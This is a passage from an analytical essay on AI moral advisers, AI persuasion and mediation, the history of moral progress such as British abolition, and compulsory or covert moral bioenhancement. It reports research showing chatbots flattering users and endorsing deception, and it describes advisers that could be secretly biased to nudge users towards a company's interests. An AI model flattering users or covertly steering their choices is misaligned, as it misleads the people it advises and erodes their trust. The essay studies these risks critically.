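| Give Tom a day to report it himself | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Leave it out | −0.6 | 0.8 | −0.20 | 0.68 |

The adviser would tell Anna to give Tom a day and her colleague to hide the result. The colleague would then have a computer's endorsement.

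Giubilini and Savulescu accept that such software would serve a psychopath as well as a saint. They therefore propose that a panel of experts install "moral filters" to stop the adviser from recommending, for instance, killing or stealing. Filters that broad would not catch an engineer who leaves one line out of a report. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, object that an adviser built on the user's principles could become an echo chamber for those principles. They add that choosing the filters is itself a moral judgement, which raises the question of who should set the standard.

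The design leaves some room for people to change their minds. A man who tells the adviser he is a utilitarian, someone who wants to do the most good for everybody, may learn that he ought to give away half his income. He might settle on giving a third, or decide that he is not a utilitarian after all. Giubilini and Savulescu count this kind of surprise as a benefit because it makes people compare their principles with their intuitions.

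### Asking questions instead

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, think an AI adviser that bases recommendations on its user's values leaves the user too passive. The user doesn't need to understand how her values led to a recommendation, so if the software stopped working, she might decide no better than she did before using it. Lara and Deckers instead propose an assistant modelled on Socrates, who questioned people's opinions without supplying his own.

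Anna would have to answer first, and the assistant would never give a verdict of its own. Suppose she says she will leave the result out because Tom would do the same for her. The assistant would check her facts by asking what evidence she has that the fault is harmless. It would ask what she means by loyalty, and whether that includes helping a friend hide a mistake. It would test her consistency, perhaps by asking whether she would accept the same reasoning from an engineer who had inspected her plane. It could explain what the main ethical theories imply and warn her if her view was unusual. If it had access to sensors, it might also point out that she had slept for four hours and was in no state to decide. Once she had decided, it would help with practical matters, such as how to raise the issue with the board.

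*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) names the design SocrAI and adds the task of training users in perspective-taking. SocrAI would not train compassion, because Lara wants it to stay neutral about values. But a neutral assistant would just as readily help a user work out what would make another person give in.

The assistant proposed by Lara and Deckers is also less neutral than it looks. They argue against obeying a moral machine partly because one built in the nineteenth century could have preserved that century's views on slavery. Yet their assistant might tell a user when her opinion departs from common sense or the law. In a slave-owning society, it would have prompted abolitionists, but not slave owners, to reconsider their views.

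According to Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?*, nobody had developed the Socratic assistant commercially, although some companies had contacted Lara about it. Users can already tell an ordinary chatbot to question them and withhold its opinion, but only those who want this will do so.

### Steering people

Other designs leave the user less to decide. In the most extreme design, which Lara and Deckers call exhaustive enhancement, people would do whatever a moral machine decided, either because a brain implant made them or because the authorities punished disobedience. Lara and Deckers object that people disagree about which moral theory the machine should follow, that its programmers could make mistakes, and that people who never make moral decisions would lose the ability to make them.

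A nudge is milder because it makes one choice easier without forbidding the others. The form for Friday's report might come with the failed test already filled in, so that Anna would have to delete it. AI could make nudges far more powerful by learning how each person behaves. If the software had detected that Anna gives in to Tom when she is tired, it could raise the subject at breakfast. Lara objects that this "hypernudging" bypasses Anna's reasoning and that she could not see it happening.

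Klincewicz prefers open argument. He imagines John, who sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese man and doesn't report it, because he grew up among people prejudiced against the Chinese. John sincerely gives justice the maximum weight in his AI adviser's settings. But when the adviser tells him that justice requires a report, he ignores it because he feels that Chinese people don't quite count. Klincewicz concludes that John needs a machine that disputes his view, with arguments drawn from theories such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics. Because people often trust machines more than they should, he thinks it might succeed where a person would fail. Relying on that excess trust is a strange way to improve someone morally, since it would teach John to defer to computers, including any that later gave him worse arguments.

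### How language models do as advisers

All these proposals came before today's chatbots, which can perform any of the roles if instructed. Researchers have also begun to build dedicated systems. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, for example, describes an adviser that combines several language models.

Galatolo and colleagues tested whether openly available models can reason as an adviser should, not just whether they reach the accepted answer. A model first had to turn an abstract value into a rule for the case at hand. For Anna, honesty might become "do not let the board think the product passed". The model then had to judge whether the likely consequences of each action fit the rule. The models differed considerably, and they were weakest at abductive reasoning, which means finding the most plausible interpretation without strict proof. This is a serious weakness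 in an adviser, because people mostly want advice when no rule clearly applies.

In *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, Wu, Wang and Liu (2026) compared four styles of advice. They instructed five leading models to act as a Socratic questioner, a comforting "guardian angel", a rational counsellor who weighs costs and principles, or a virtue exemplar who combines the other three. Each model worked through six dilemmas, including one much like Anna's, in which an employee discovers fraud and is afraid to report it. Two people rated about a fifth of the conversations, and the lead researcher rated the rest alone.

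| Style | Average rating out of 7 | Score after the adjustment for evenness |
|---|---|---|
| Socratic questioner | 5.95 | 4.60 |
| Guardian angel | 5.92 | 4.86 |
| Virtue exemplar | 5.64 | 5.36 |
| Rational counsellor | 4.02 | 3.13 |

Wu and colleagues rank the virtue exemplar first, but only after marking down styles that did well on some qualities and badly on others. They had told the exemplar to balance inquiry, empathy and analysis, so its even scores may show little more than that the models followed instructions. The rational counsellor scored low partly because the scale rewards neutrality, emotional sensitivity and a warm relationship. Above all, nobody in the study had a real dilemma. The user's side of each conversation came from a script, so the ratings measure how helpful the advice looked rather than whether it helped anyone.

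Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, measured effects on people. They had 217 students discuss by text, for ten minutes, whether a self-driving car should protect its passenger, protect pedestrians or treat every life equally. About a third of the 93 three-member groups were all human. In the others, one member was secretly an AI model, instructed either to be supportive and seek consensus or to be sceptical and raise objections. Most students with an AI teammate failed to spot it.

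Two trained people then coded what the students wrote. The score was the share of a student's claims that came with a reason or a qualification. It averaged 0.86 with the supportive AI, 0.77 with the contrarian AI and 0.76 in the all-human groups. Only the supportive AI made a clear difference, with an effect size of roughly 0.4. The measure is rather generous, because a bad reason counts as much as a good one. About a fifth of the students changed their decision after the discussion, and the type of group made no clear difference to how many did.

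This result counts against the idea that an adviser must contradict people to make them think. Perhaps a friendly teammate makes students comfortable enough to explain themselves. But the discussion was short and the students had nothing at stake, whereas Anna could lose a friend or her job.

### Flattery

When only one side of a quarrel consults an AI, its support can discourage reconciliation. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Participants who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

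This is some of the most relevant evidence on AI advice, because it concerns real disputes and measures whether people intend to make peace. Flattering replies made participants less willing to do so. Participants also rated these replies as better, trusted the flattering model more and were keener to use it again. A company that trains its chatbot to please customers will therefore tend to produce a bad moral adviser without intending to.

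The supportive AI in Jin and colleagues' study may have avoided this problem because it spoke to two people at once and tried to bring them together. A private chatbot gets only Anna's account. If she complains that Tom is bullying her, it has no way to learn that he has spent a week trying to get the launch postponed.

Lara and Deckers hoped to make their assistant more trustworthy by matching its language to the user's personality and emotional state. Cheng and colleagues' results make that approach look risky. An assistant that sounds like its user and mirrors her mood is already closer to agreeing with her, so the designers would have to check regularly that it still asked unwelcome questions.

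### Persuasion and the maker's values

An adviser that refuses to flatter has to persuade people in some other way, and AI systems have become very good at persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

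The donations matter because they show that a conversation can change what people do, not only how they reason. This gives some support to Lara and Deckers, who admit that their assistant cannot directly correct weak motivation but hope that good arguments will do so indirectly. Professional ethicists behave no better than other professors, which casts doubt on that hope. A donation is also a single act that usually costs the giver little, and persuading a chief executive to give up a year's lead over a rival would be much harder.

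Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, warn that a manufacturer could program an AI adviser to nudge users towards choices that benefit the company or its business partners. They suggest that independent bodies certify advisers, as such bodies might certify human professionals, and that an adviser always give detailed reasons for its recommendations.

Giving reasons is a weak protection against a system that can argue better than a debating champion, since it could produce plausible reasons for biased advice. Suppose that half of all engineers in Anna's position would normally report the failed test, and a company that benefits from fast launches adjusts its AI adviser so that only 48% do. No single user could notice the change, but across a million such decisions it would mean 20,000 more unreported failures. An auditor who compared 10,000 users with 10,000 similar people who used an unbiased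 adviser would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Certification could catch this kind of bias, but only if auditors could see what thousands of users went on to do, and few companies or users would want that information handed over.

The bias need not be deliberate. If most people in a country consult the same two or three AI advisers, the sincere opinions of the advisers' makers could spread through the population within a few years, leaving people with fewer things to disagree about.

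### Mediating between people who disagree

AI can also help groups agree without advising anyone on what is right. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system that Google DeepMind trained for this purpose. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would support, then revised them after the members ranked and criticised them.

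In experiments with more than 5,000 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time. Group members' views also tended to move closer together. The statements participants liked most respected the majority's position but also took the minority's objections into account.

A preference of 56% is modest, but an AI mediator only has to be about as good as a human to be useful, because it can work with thousands of groups at once. Participants also need to do little more than accept their differences, so the approach would suit the negotiations over AI that rival companies and governments may need.

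Such negotiators would have reasons for caution that the British volunteers did not. A mediator needs to know what each side would settle for, which neither side wants its rival to find out. One of the negotiating companies might also have built the mediator. And a well-worded statement doesn't bind anyone, so the negotiators, like the two tribes in the valley, would still need someone to enforce it.

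In Jin and colleagues' experiment, discussions with either kind of AI teammate covered fewer themes than discussions among humans. This is another reason for care, because a narrower discussion may help a group finish on time but could also keep an awkward concern from coming up.

### People who will not ask

Lara concedes that his AI assistant will attract only people who already think their lives are worth examining. Like a voluntary compassion course, it would not reach someone planning a massacre.

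An attacker may still use AI for other purposes, such as getting help with a laboratory method. He then has to describe at least part of what he is doing, and a general-purpose model could respond with questions as well as information. In principle, an adviser built into the powerful tool itself would therefore reach some people whom no course could. But a model that recognises such a request can refuse it, which protects the public even if the attacker's character stays the same. Questions would add most in doubtful cases, where someone is angry but has not yet decided what to do.

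Advice can also backfire with such people. Klincewicz considers someone who has lived for years in a place where violence earns respect. If a sensor warns him that he is getting angry, he may take the warning as a signal to get ready to fight. A flattering chatbot could be even worse, because it might agree with a lonely man, night after night, that his enemies have treated him unforgivably.

The people most likely to benefit are those in between, such as Anna, who want to do right but are under pressure not to. Many decisions about AI safety probably depend on people like her. An adviser that strengthened the resolve of a few hundred engineers could do some good even if it never influenced a terrorist, provided the engineers' employers did not choose it.

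### Using the technology to make people fit for it

The proposal to improve people with AI before AI spreads is circular. AI is dangerous in the hands of people as they are, so they must become better before they get it, but the proposal is to make them better by giving them AI. Learner drivers face a similar problem, since they can learn to drive only by driving, and they get round it with dual controls, empty car parks and simulators. An AI adviser could get round it too, if people had the adviser before they had access to the dangerous uses of AI, or without ever having that access.

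The order makes a large difference. Suppose a million people gain a dangerous skill on the same day, and each would have a one in 100 million chance of misusing it in any year without an adviser. Suppose too that an adviser cuts that chance by a tenth for every year the adviser has been in use.

| When the adviser comes into use | Chance of a catastrophe in the first ten years of the skill |
|---|---|
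| Never | 9.5% |
| Five years after the skill | 8.7% |
| At the same time | 6.3% |
| Five years before | 3.8% |
| Ten years before | 2.2% |

The calculation assumes that the adviser lowers people's willingness to do serious harm by 10% every year, and that it affects dangerous people as much as everyone else. No trial has found a lasting effect close to that size. Even under these generous assumptions, an adviser that arrives late achieves very little, because people have the skill to do serious harm for years before their motives improve.

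Persuasive AI seems to have spread before AI that could give an amateur a biologist's skills. Hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots by the summer of 2025, when the laboratory trial with novices in Boston found no clear sign that AI helped them with the steps of building a virus. But nobody used that time to spread a tested moral adviser. People got general assistants that tend to flatter them, and newer models may already be able to give amateurs those skills.

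Separating the moral adviser from the dangerous uses of AI looks more promising than trying to improve people's morals before those uses spread. A moral adviser doesn't need to know how to grow cells or break into a computer network. A company could offer everyone a model that had never learned such things, and keep its most capable systems for people it had checked. People could then get moral advice from AI without also getting its dangerous capabilities, but only if the company can restrict its strongest systems. If it can do that reliably, improving everybody's morals becomes much less urgent. Otherwise, people will be able to use the dangerous systems on the same phone as the safe adviser.

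Even the safe version could do harm, because it has to persuade people to be useful. A government that controlled an adviser everyone carried and trusted could do a great deal to keep itself in power, a danger Amodei fears more than lone attackers. Society would therefore need trustworthy people to run the adviser before it had improved anyone's character.

A second circularity arises when people try to judge whether the adviser has worked. A person whose moral capacities have changed must judge the change with those same capacities, which Giubilini and Savulescu discuss as the "bootstrapping problem". They argue that an external adviser has an advantage over a drug, because a user can examine and reject its recommendation more easily than she can inspect her own altered feelings. They admit that this does not fully solve the problem, because she would judge the advice by the values she had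 given the software.

Their advantage also shrinks with use. After Anna has followed the adviser for ten years, her sense of what counts as a good reason may come largely from it, so her approval would be poor evidence that it had improved her. She could write down her views before she starts and reread them later, but she might then find them naive. People who had never used the adviser would be better judges, especially those affected by her decisions. Researchers would therefore need to keep some groups from using it for years, which would be hard with a product meant to reach everyone as early as possible.

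## Whether moral progress can be brought about on purpose

An AI adviser could change millions of people without improving them, so anyone who sets out to produce moral progress has to say what would count as progress. *vindicating moral progress* (2021), an article on the American Philosophical Association's blog, separates this question from the factual question of whether a particular change meets the standard. A historian can count the countries that have banned flogging, but she can't tell from the count whether a ban is an improvement.

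### What would count as better

Suppose an education minister has to decide whether schools should teach that it is wrong to kill pigs for food. If she is a moral realist, she believes that moral claims can be true whatever anyone thinks of them, so she would include the lesson if she thought it was true. If someone accused her of imposing present values on the future, she could answer that a doctor imposes nothing by teaching that smoking causes cancer. Her difficulty is knowing which lessons are true, because a minister in 1850 might have felt just as sure that wives should obey their husbands.

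*A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (Huemer 2016) argues that values have become steadily more liberal over human history, and that the best explanation is that liberalism is objectively correct. *Explaining historical moral convergence* (Hopster 2019) replies that the historical record fits moral realism less well than Huemer suggests, and that anti-realists can explain it better. Forethought lists several explanations that don't require any moral truth. For example, liberal countries may have happened to win the decisive wars, or industrial economies may reward liberal attitudes. If industry is the cause, the trend might not continue in an economy where human labour has no value.

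An anti-realist, who denies that there are moral truths independent of what people value, can still have a standard for moral progress, such as what people would want if they corrected their factual mistakes and thought the matter over. She would include the lesson about pigs if she expected well-informed people to end up agreeing with it. She can admit that she is passing on present values, because every generation does, and a school that never mentions pigs also teaches children something about them. Her answer is weaker if the change would be permanent, because future people could no longer think the matter over for themselves.

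A liberal who wants only agreed minimum rules would leave pigs out and teach that people who disagree about meat must not attack each other over it. This standard imposes less than the other two, but it still restricts a believer whose religion tells him to punish sinners, and it does nothing for the pigs. It is nevertheless the most practical standard for making dangerous technology safer, because moral realists and anti-realists can both accept it without settling their argument.

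### Explanations of past progress

Anyone hoping to repeat past moral progress needs to know what caused it. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer attributed much of it to reasoning. A villager who wants his neighbours to accept his conduct has to offer reasons that they could accept too, not just say that it suits him. He may then notice that the same reasons apply to people in the village across the river, and find it hard to explain why the river should matter. If Singer is right, teaching people to reason should widen their moral circles. However, professional ethicists behave much like other people, which suggests that widening people's moral beliefs does not always change their behaviour.

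Buchanan and Powell (2016), in *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress*, put more weight on the conditions in which people grow up. They think children can develop either an inclusive or an exclusive morality, and that signs of threat from other groups push them towards the exclusive kind. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, they call inclusive morality a "luxury good" because it is likely to be widespread and stable only where people have escaped the harsh conditions of early human life, such as physical danger, parasites, fierce competition between groups and a lack of institutions for peaceful cooperation. On this account, a government could improve people's morals by making their lives safer, but the gains could erode if the dangers returned or if a politician persuaded enough voters that they had.

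Other accounts give less credit to good motives. In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah points out that people had heard good arguments against duelling and foot-binding long before either died out. He thinks the practices ended when they began to bring shame instead of honour. The essay *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* attributes much of the growth of the moral circle to practical judgements of cost. It argues that most people know the ethical objections to factory-farmed chicken but respond mainly to the cost of the alternatives. If so, a company that made cheap meat without animals might do more for chickens than ethics classes would.

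### The campaign against British slavery

British abolition is a good test of these explanations because campaigners set out to end a profitable practice and succeeded. British ships carried more than three million Africans in the eighteenth century, according to Walvin's *Abolishing the slave trade*. UK Parliament's *1807 abolition of the slave trade* recounts that Thomas Clarkson, Granville Sharp and others founded a society in 1787 to abolish the trade. Parliament abolished it in 1807 but did not pass an act to free the slaves in Britain's colonies until 1833.

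Argument alone had achieved little before 1787. Kaufmann and Pape (1999) write in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* that by the middle of the eighteenth century most Britons had long considered slavery immoral because they believed all men had a right to liberty. Yet no significant group pressed for action until the early 1780s. Reasoning of the kind Singer describes had widened people's beliefs but had not moved them to do anything costly.

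Much of the missing motive came from religion. The campaign's core supporters were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists. Many believed that God would punish a nation that tolerated slavery, and took the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as evidence of his anger. They also saw the slave-owning planters as allies of the aristocrats and clergy who barred Dissenters from universities and public offices. They recognised Africans as God's children, but Kaufmann and Pape think fear for England did more to make them accept high costs.

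The campaigners then organised on a scale Britain had not seen before. By 1792 they had sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, equivalent to almost a fifth of adult men. Women led boycotts of slave-grown sugar, according to Historic England's *Ending Slavery*, and supporters spread the message with badges and images. The table lists the campaigners' actions alongside events they could not control.

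| Years | What campaigners did | What circumstances supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1787–1792 | Set up local committees and organised mass petitions | A public that already thought slavery wrong | The Commons backed gradual abolition, but the Lords delayed it |
| 1793–1805 | Kept bringing bills to Parliament | War with revolutionary France, which made all reform look dangerous | Repeated defeats |
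| 1806–1807 | Pressed their case again | A new government, and less fear of revolution | Parliament abolished the trade |
| 1823–1833 | Built up 1,300 local societies and got candidates to promise their votes | An economic depression, a wider electorate and anger at the planters' brutality | Parliament voted to free the slaves |

Politicians who did not share the campaigners' faith had their own reasons to help. Conservative aristocrats wanted to look responsive to the public, and ending the slave trade threatened them less than giving more people the vote. After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21% of voters, so a government that ignored them risked losing office. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that this balance of political power mattered most. The campaigners could prepare for a favourable moment but had no control over when it came.

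Economic self-interest does not explain the abolitionist campaign itself well. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery once it was no longer profitable. In *Beyond and against capitalism*, Stamatov (2014) responds that later research found slavery and the slave trade fitted well into the new capitalist economy, and that investors in the trade normally earned a little under 10%. The historian Thomas Haskell suggested that complex markets made merchants more humane by teaching them to think about the distant consequences of their actions. Yet slave traders ran some of the most complex businesses of the time, and Stamatov writes that not one of them joined the abolitionists.

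Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain lost about 5,000 lives suppressing the Atlantic slave trade, as well as 1.8% of its national income a year for sixty years. The income figure is uncertain because most of it is trade that Britain might otherwise have had. The patrols, courts and diplomacy cost only about 0.05% of national income. But moral opposition to the trade was the dominant reason Parliament voted to keep the naval patrols, according to a study by Gwee and Tan described in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025).

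Buchanan and Powell's theory fits only part of this history. Fear of revolution stopped the campaign in the 1790s, and abolition passed once that fear had eased. But the vote to free the slaves followed several years of depression and riots, when many Britons felt insecure. Perhaps this later unrest had a different effect because it set Britons against each other instead of against foreigners. Enslaved people also did much to bring about their own freedom. The slaves of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had freed themselves by 1804, and many Britons turned against the planters in Jamaica after their savage response to a revolt there in 1831.

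A committed minority won the help of the powerful British state against slavery without first making the whole population more compassionate. The main Dissenting groups made up only about 3.5% of English adults in 1807. Slave-owners did not have to become better people either. According to the Victorian Web, the 1833 abolition act gave them £20 million in compensation, while the slaves received nothing. Britain also bribed and threatened other countries into giving up the slave trade, and fought a short war against Brazil over it in 1850.

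This case does not show that determined campaigners usually succeed. Kaufmann and Pape chose it because it was the most expensive international moral effort in modern history, and they could find no other clear example of its kind. Campaigns that failed are also commemorated less often.

### Empathy among American students

Feelings can change without any campaign, and they can also change back. *Changes in dispositional empathy in American college students over time* (2011), by Sara Konrath and colleagues, pooled 72 samples, totaling 13,737 students, who had answered the same questionnaire between 1979 and 2009. Empathic concern fell most sharply, followed by perspective-taking. Language Log's *Psycho kids today* gives the fitted scores for empathic concern, which fell about 10% over the thirty years, from 4.06 to 3.64.

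The decline had already ended by the time it received a lot of attention. *Empathy trends in American youth between 1979 and 2018* (2024) extended the series and found that both qualities had risen since 2009. Two nationally representative surveys showed similar rises. Scientific American puts the low point in 2007, while Konrath, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Kids Are Alright*, say empathy began to rise after the Great Recession. NonProfit PRO reports that economic conditions played no major part in the changes, which weakens the suggestion that hardship brought people together.

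These scores are students' self-reports, so they may reflect changing ideas of how a good person should answer. Even so, the recovery shows why moral programmes need a comparison group. If a government had introduced compassion lessons in every American college in 2008, it would have seen scores rise for the next ten years and might well have credited the lessons, with no way to tell their effect from a change that was coming anyway.

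Laws can go backwards too. Revolutionary France abolished slavery in the 1790s, and Napoleon restored it in 1802. Forethought points out that factory farming did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals. *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* adds that children have lost much of their freedom to wander. A parent who puts safety first might call that progress, so what counts as a reversal depends on the standard used. Buchanan and Powell accept that the world has recently become more inclusive in some ways, but they think further inclusion is not inevitable and perhaps not even probable.

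### Would more reflection bring people together?

Some people hope that powerful AI will produce moral progress by helping everyone think more clearly. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers whether most people with power would then come to aim at the good, which means wanting to do whatever is best and changing course if they learn that something else is better. A woman who gives money to a donkey sanctuary because she loves donkeys meets this condition only if she would move her money if she learned that it could do more good elsewhere.

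Forethought thinks present agreement is a poor guide to what such people would decide. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose. A person who wants everyone to feel as much pleasure as possible and a person who wants everyone to get what they ask for can both support a new hospital today. Once technology has cured most diseases, the first might want to keep people in permanent bliss, which the second might regard as a disaster. Forethought compares them to walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions and may be very far apart after a hundred miles, though they are close together after ten metres.

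Past progress does not reassure Forethought much either. People today got their values from the history they are judging, so they would probably see progress whichever way history had gone. *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* similarly argues that a trend towards present standards looks equally good whether those standards are discoveries or fads.

Better advice and greater wealth might not help moral progress as much as people expect. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, and people may choose AI advisers in the same way. Richer people could afford to be more generous, but Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires, who own about $16 trillion, give away around $50 billion a year. That is only about 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return.

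Forethought mainly argues that people are unlikely to converge on the right values whether moral realism is true or false. If realism is true, the correct morality may be so strange that people refuse to learn it, or learn it and don't act on it. If realism is false, people who start with different values and think about them in different ways have little reason to end up with the same ones. Even two people who agree that only pleasure matters might disagree about which pleasures are best.

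The best reply is that reflection does not seem to change people's moral views at random. Someone who has changed her mind about hitting children can usually explain why in terms her younger self would have understood, and she would rarely be persuaded back. If good arguments move people in the same direction, then longer reflection may bring their views closer together. The abolitionists also show that people sometimes make large sacrifices for a moral belief, although much of their motive was fear of God. Forethought can answer that people who reflect today mostly share a culture and feel pressure to conform, so their agreement may not last among people who can redesign their own minds. Neither side has evidence about reflection on that scale.

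Forethought also asks about much more than safety: whether humanity will reach a future nearly as good as the best possible one. Will MacAskill, one of the essay's two authors, guesses that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is only 5% to 10% of the best possible future's value. People could fall far short of that ideal and still agree not to release engineered viruses. Forethought's doubts therefore count heavily against relying on reflection to produce ideal values, but much less against trying to spread a few minimum rules.

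### Decades against months

The campaign against slavery took 20 years to end Britain's own slave trade and 46 to win the vote to free Britain's slaves. The Atlantic trade as a whole lasted until 1867, eighty years after the campaign began. AI has been improving on a much shorter timescale. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would take. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put the figure at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and said its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

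The length of tasks that AI models can complete has grown more than 250-fold in about three years. The British abolitionists lost their first big vote in Parliament more than three years after founding their society. METR's January figures implied that task length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of about four months, based on tasks that models complete 80% of the time. If a moral campaign today worked ten times as fast as the one that ended Britain's slave trade, it would take two years. If task length kept doubling every four months, it would grow 64-fold in that time.

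The two speeds are not strictly comparable. METR's tasks come mostly from software work, and a model that handles tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. The trend may also slow. But if Amodei is even roughly right about when powerful AI will arrive, a moral change that takes decades would come too late to help make that arrival safe.

Some moral changes have been much quicker. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, whose religion included polygamy. Under intense pressure from the American government, the church's president announced in 1890 that God had told him to prohibit new plural marriages, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Germany and Japan embraced democratic values after losing the Second World War. In all three cases a stronger power forced rapid change, and much of the change in belief came afterwards. These examples suggest that institutions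 can change conduct quickly, but they give little reason to think that persuasion alone can.

### The danger of succeeding too quickly

A method that did change people's values within a few years would create a different problem, because its designers might be wrong. Suppose critics typically need thirty years to expose a serious moral mistake. If a movement based on such a mistake takes fifty years to win over the public, critics have time to correct it first. If the movement wins in five years, the public holds the mistaken values for another twenty-five before critics expose the error. If a powerful AI permanently fixes those values in the meantime, the critics' discovery comes too late to change them.

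Even the abolitionists would have been dangerous people to trust with a permanent decision. They were right about slavery, but according to Kaufmann and Pape, most of them knew little about African cultures and had little respect for them. They hoped to turn freed slaves into pious Christians and docile, productive workers. If they had been able to fix the world's values in 1833, they might have preserved those ambitions along with their hatred of slavery. Because they lacked that power, later generations could reject those ambitions while still opposing slavery.

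Forethought warns that some false ideas may spread very easily and discourage people from reconsidering them. If a popular AI adviser spread one, early decisions about AI might rule out better futures before anyone noticed the mistake, even without a tyrant. That risk is also why Anthis wants moral circles to widen before those decisions are made.

Buchanan and Powell favour putting more effort into improving how societies form and correct their moral beliefs. This could mean protecting critics, teaching people about common biases, or giving those harmed by a policy a way to be heard. These measures would help whether or not people today hold the right moral views about pigs. But they are slow, and people who want to exclude others could win a free debate.

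Some values are safer to spread quickly than others. A rule against releasing engineered viruses could safely spread in a year and last forever, since it is hard to imagine a moral discovery that would make people regret it. Rules on how to treat digital minds should stay open to revision for much longer, because nobody yet knows whether such minds would suffer or what they would want.

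## How many people must change, and whether they may be compelled

Everyone could safely adopt a rule against releasing engineered viruses, but the people most likely to break it would probably be the last to accept it. Every voluntary scheme for improving people's motives has this problem. It has led some philosophers to propose making moral enhancement compulsory, and one to propose giving it secretly.

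### The people a programme misses

In the earlier example, a million users together misuse a technology about once a year on average, which gives a 63% chance of catastrophe each year. Suppose a treatment made anyone who took it completely safe, which no known drug or course comes close to doing. If a random 90% of the users took it, the expected number of misuses would fall to 0.1 a year and the yearly chance of catastrophe to about 10%.

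Volunteers are not a random sample, though. If the 10% of people who refuse account for half the danger, the expected number of misuses falls only to 0.5 a year, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe is still about 39%.

| Users who take the treatment | Share of the danger among the rest | Yearly chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 63% |
| 90%, at random | 10% | 10% |
| 99%, at random | 1% | 1% |
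| 90%, mostly the safer ones | 50% | 39% |
| 90%, nearly all of them harmless | 90% | 59% |

Compulsion would reduce this problem without ending it. Someone planning an attack has the strongest reason to bribe a doctor or buy a forged certificate. If 1% of users evade a compulsory treatment and account for a fifth of the danger, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 18%. The chance is the same if nobody evades the treatment but a fifth of the danger comes from countries that refuse to join.

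### Compulsory, voluntary or secret

In 2008, Persson and Savulescu argued that safe moral enhancements should be "obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water", because those who most need them are least inclined to take them (quoted in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*). They have since moved away from this position, and Harris complains that they have not noticed how far. At first they wanted to ensure that nobody would cause a catastrophe, but now they talk of improving people's motivation.

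*The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* argues that a voluntary programme might be enough. When enough people are immune through vaccination, an infection can't spread, so unvaccinated people are protected too. Behaviour also spreads from person to person. The paper cites a study of workplaces in which people who were treated rudely were then rude to colleagues who had never met the original offender. If enough people took a moral enhancement, those who refused would meet fewer bad examples and more good ones.

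This could work for everyday conduct, such as wasting energy or cheating on taxes. It is less promising against a single catastrophic attack, because breaking the chain of imitation can't prevent the first one. Better company might keep some people from becoming extremists, but someone looking for others who share his hatred can find them online even if only one person in a thousand does. The paper acknowledges that small groups could still cause ultimate harm, and that police and counterterrorism would have to deal with them. It also acknowledges that nobody knows how many people would have to take the treatment, and that the number might be too high to reach without compulsion.

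The philosopher Vojin Rakić accepts that moral bioenhancement may be necessary but insists that it be voluntary. He would have governments encourage it alongside the moral education that is already compulsory. He argues that forcing it on everyone would destroy the freedom that makes human life distinctively human, and would therefore be a form of ultimate harm. Persson and Savulescu reply that nobody has unlimited free will. They argue that disgust already stops people from eating faeces, and an aversion to hurting others restrains most of them, yet nobody is worse off for either. Rakić answers that people either have free will or lack it, and that compulsory enhancement would take it away.

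Rakić's answer is too broad. A drug that made a man slightly less willing to hit people would leave him just as able to choose a career, a wife or a religion, so it is hard to see what threshold he would have crossed. Rakić also has to explain why people would volunteer. He suggests they would do so to become happier, since he thinks moral people tend to be happier. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* casts doubt on this, because many people were wary even of a COVID-19 vaccine that would protect them personally.

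Parker Crutchfield, a medical ethicist, goes furthest in defending compulsion. In *Compulsory moral bioenhancement should be covert* (2018), he argues that if moral bioenhancement ought to be compulsory, it is a matter of public health, and that under public health ethics it is better to give it to people without their knowledge. In *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good* (2021), he drops the "if" and argues that everyone should receive a morally enhancing substance without knowing it. He thinks people now lack the capacities to prevent the suffering that pandemics, climate change or asteroids could cause, and that they owe it to future generations to do better.

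Secrecy has the advantage that nobody would evade a treatment they had never heard of, and the government would not have to fine or jail anyone for refusing. But the philosopher Alexander Zambrano objects that a secret programme would fail the usual conditions for restricting liberty to protect public health, and that it would undermine autonomy more than an open one. Crutchfield rejects both objections in his reply, *It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* (2019).

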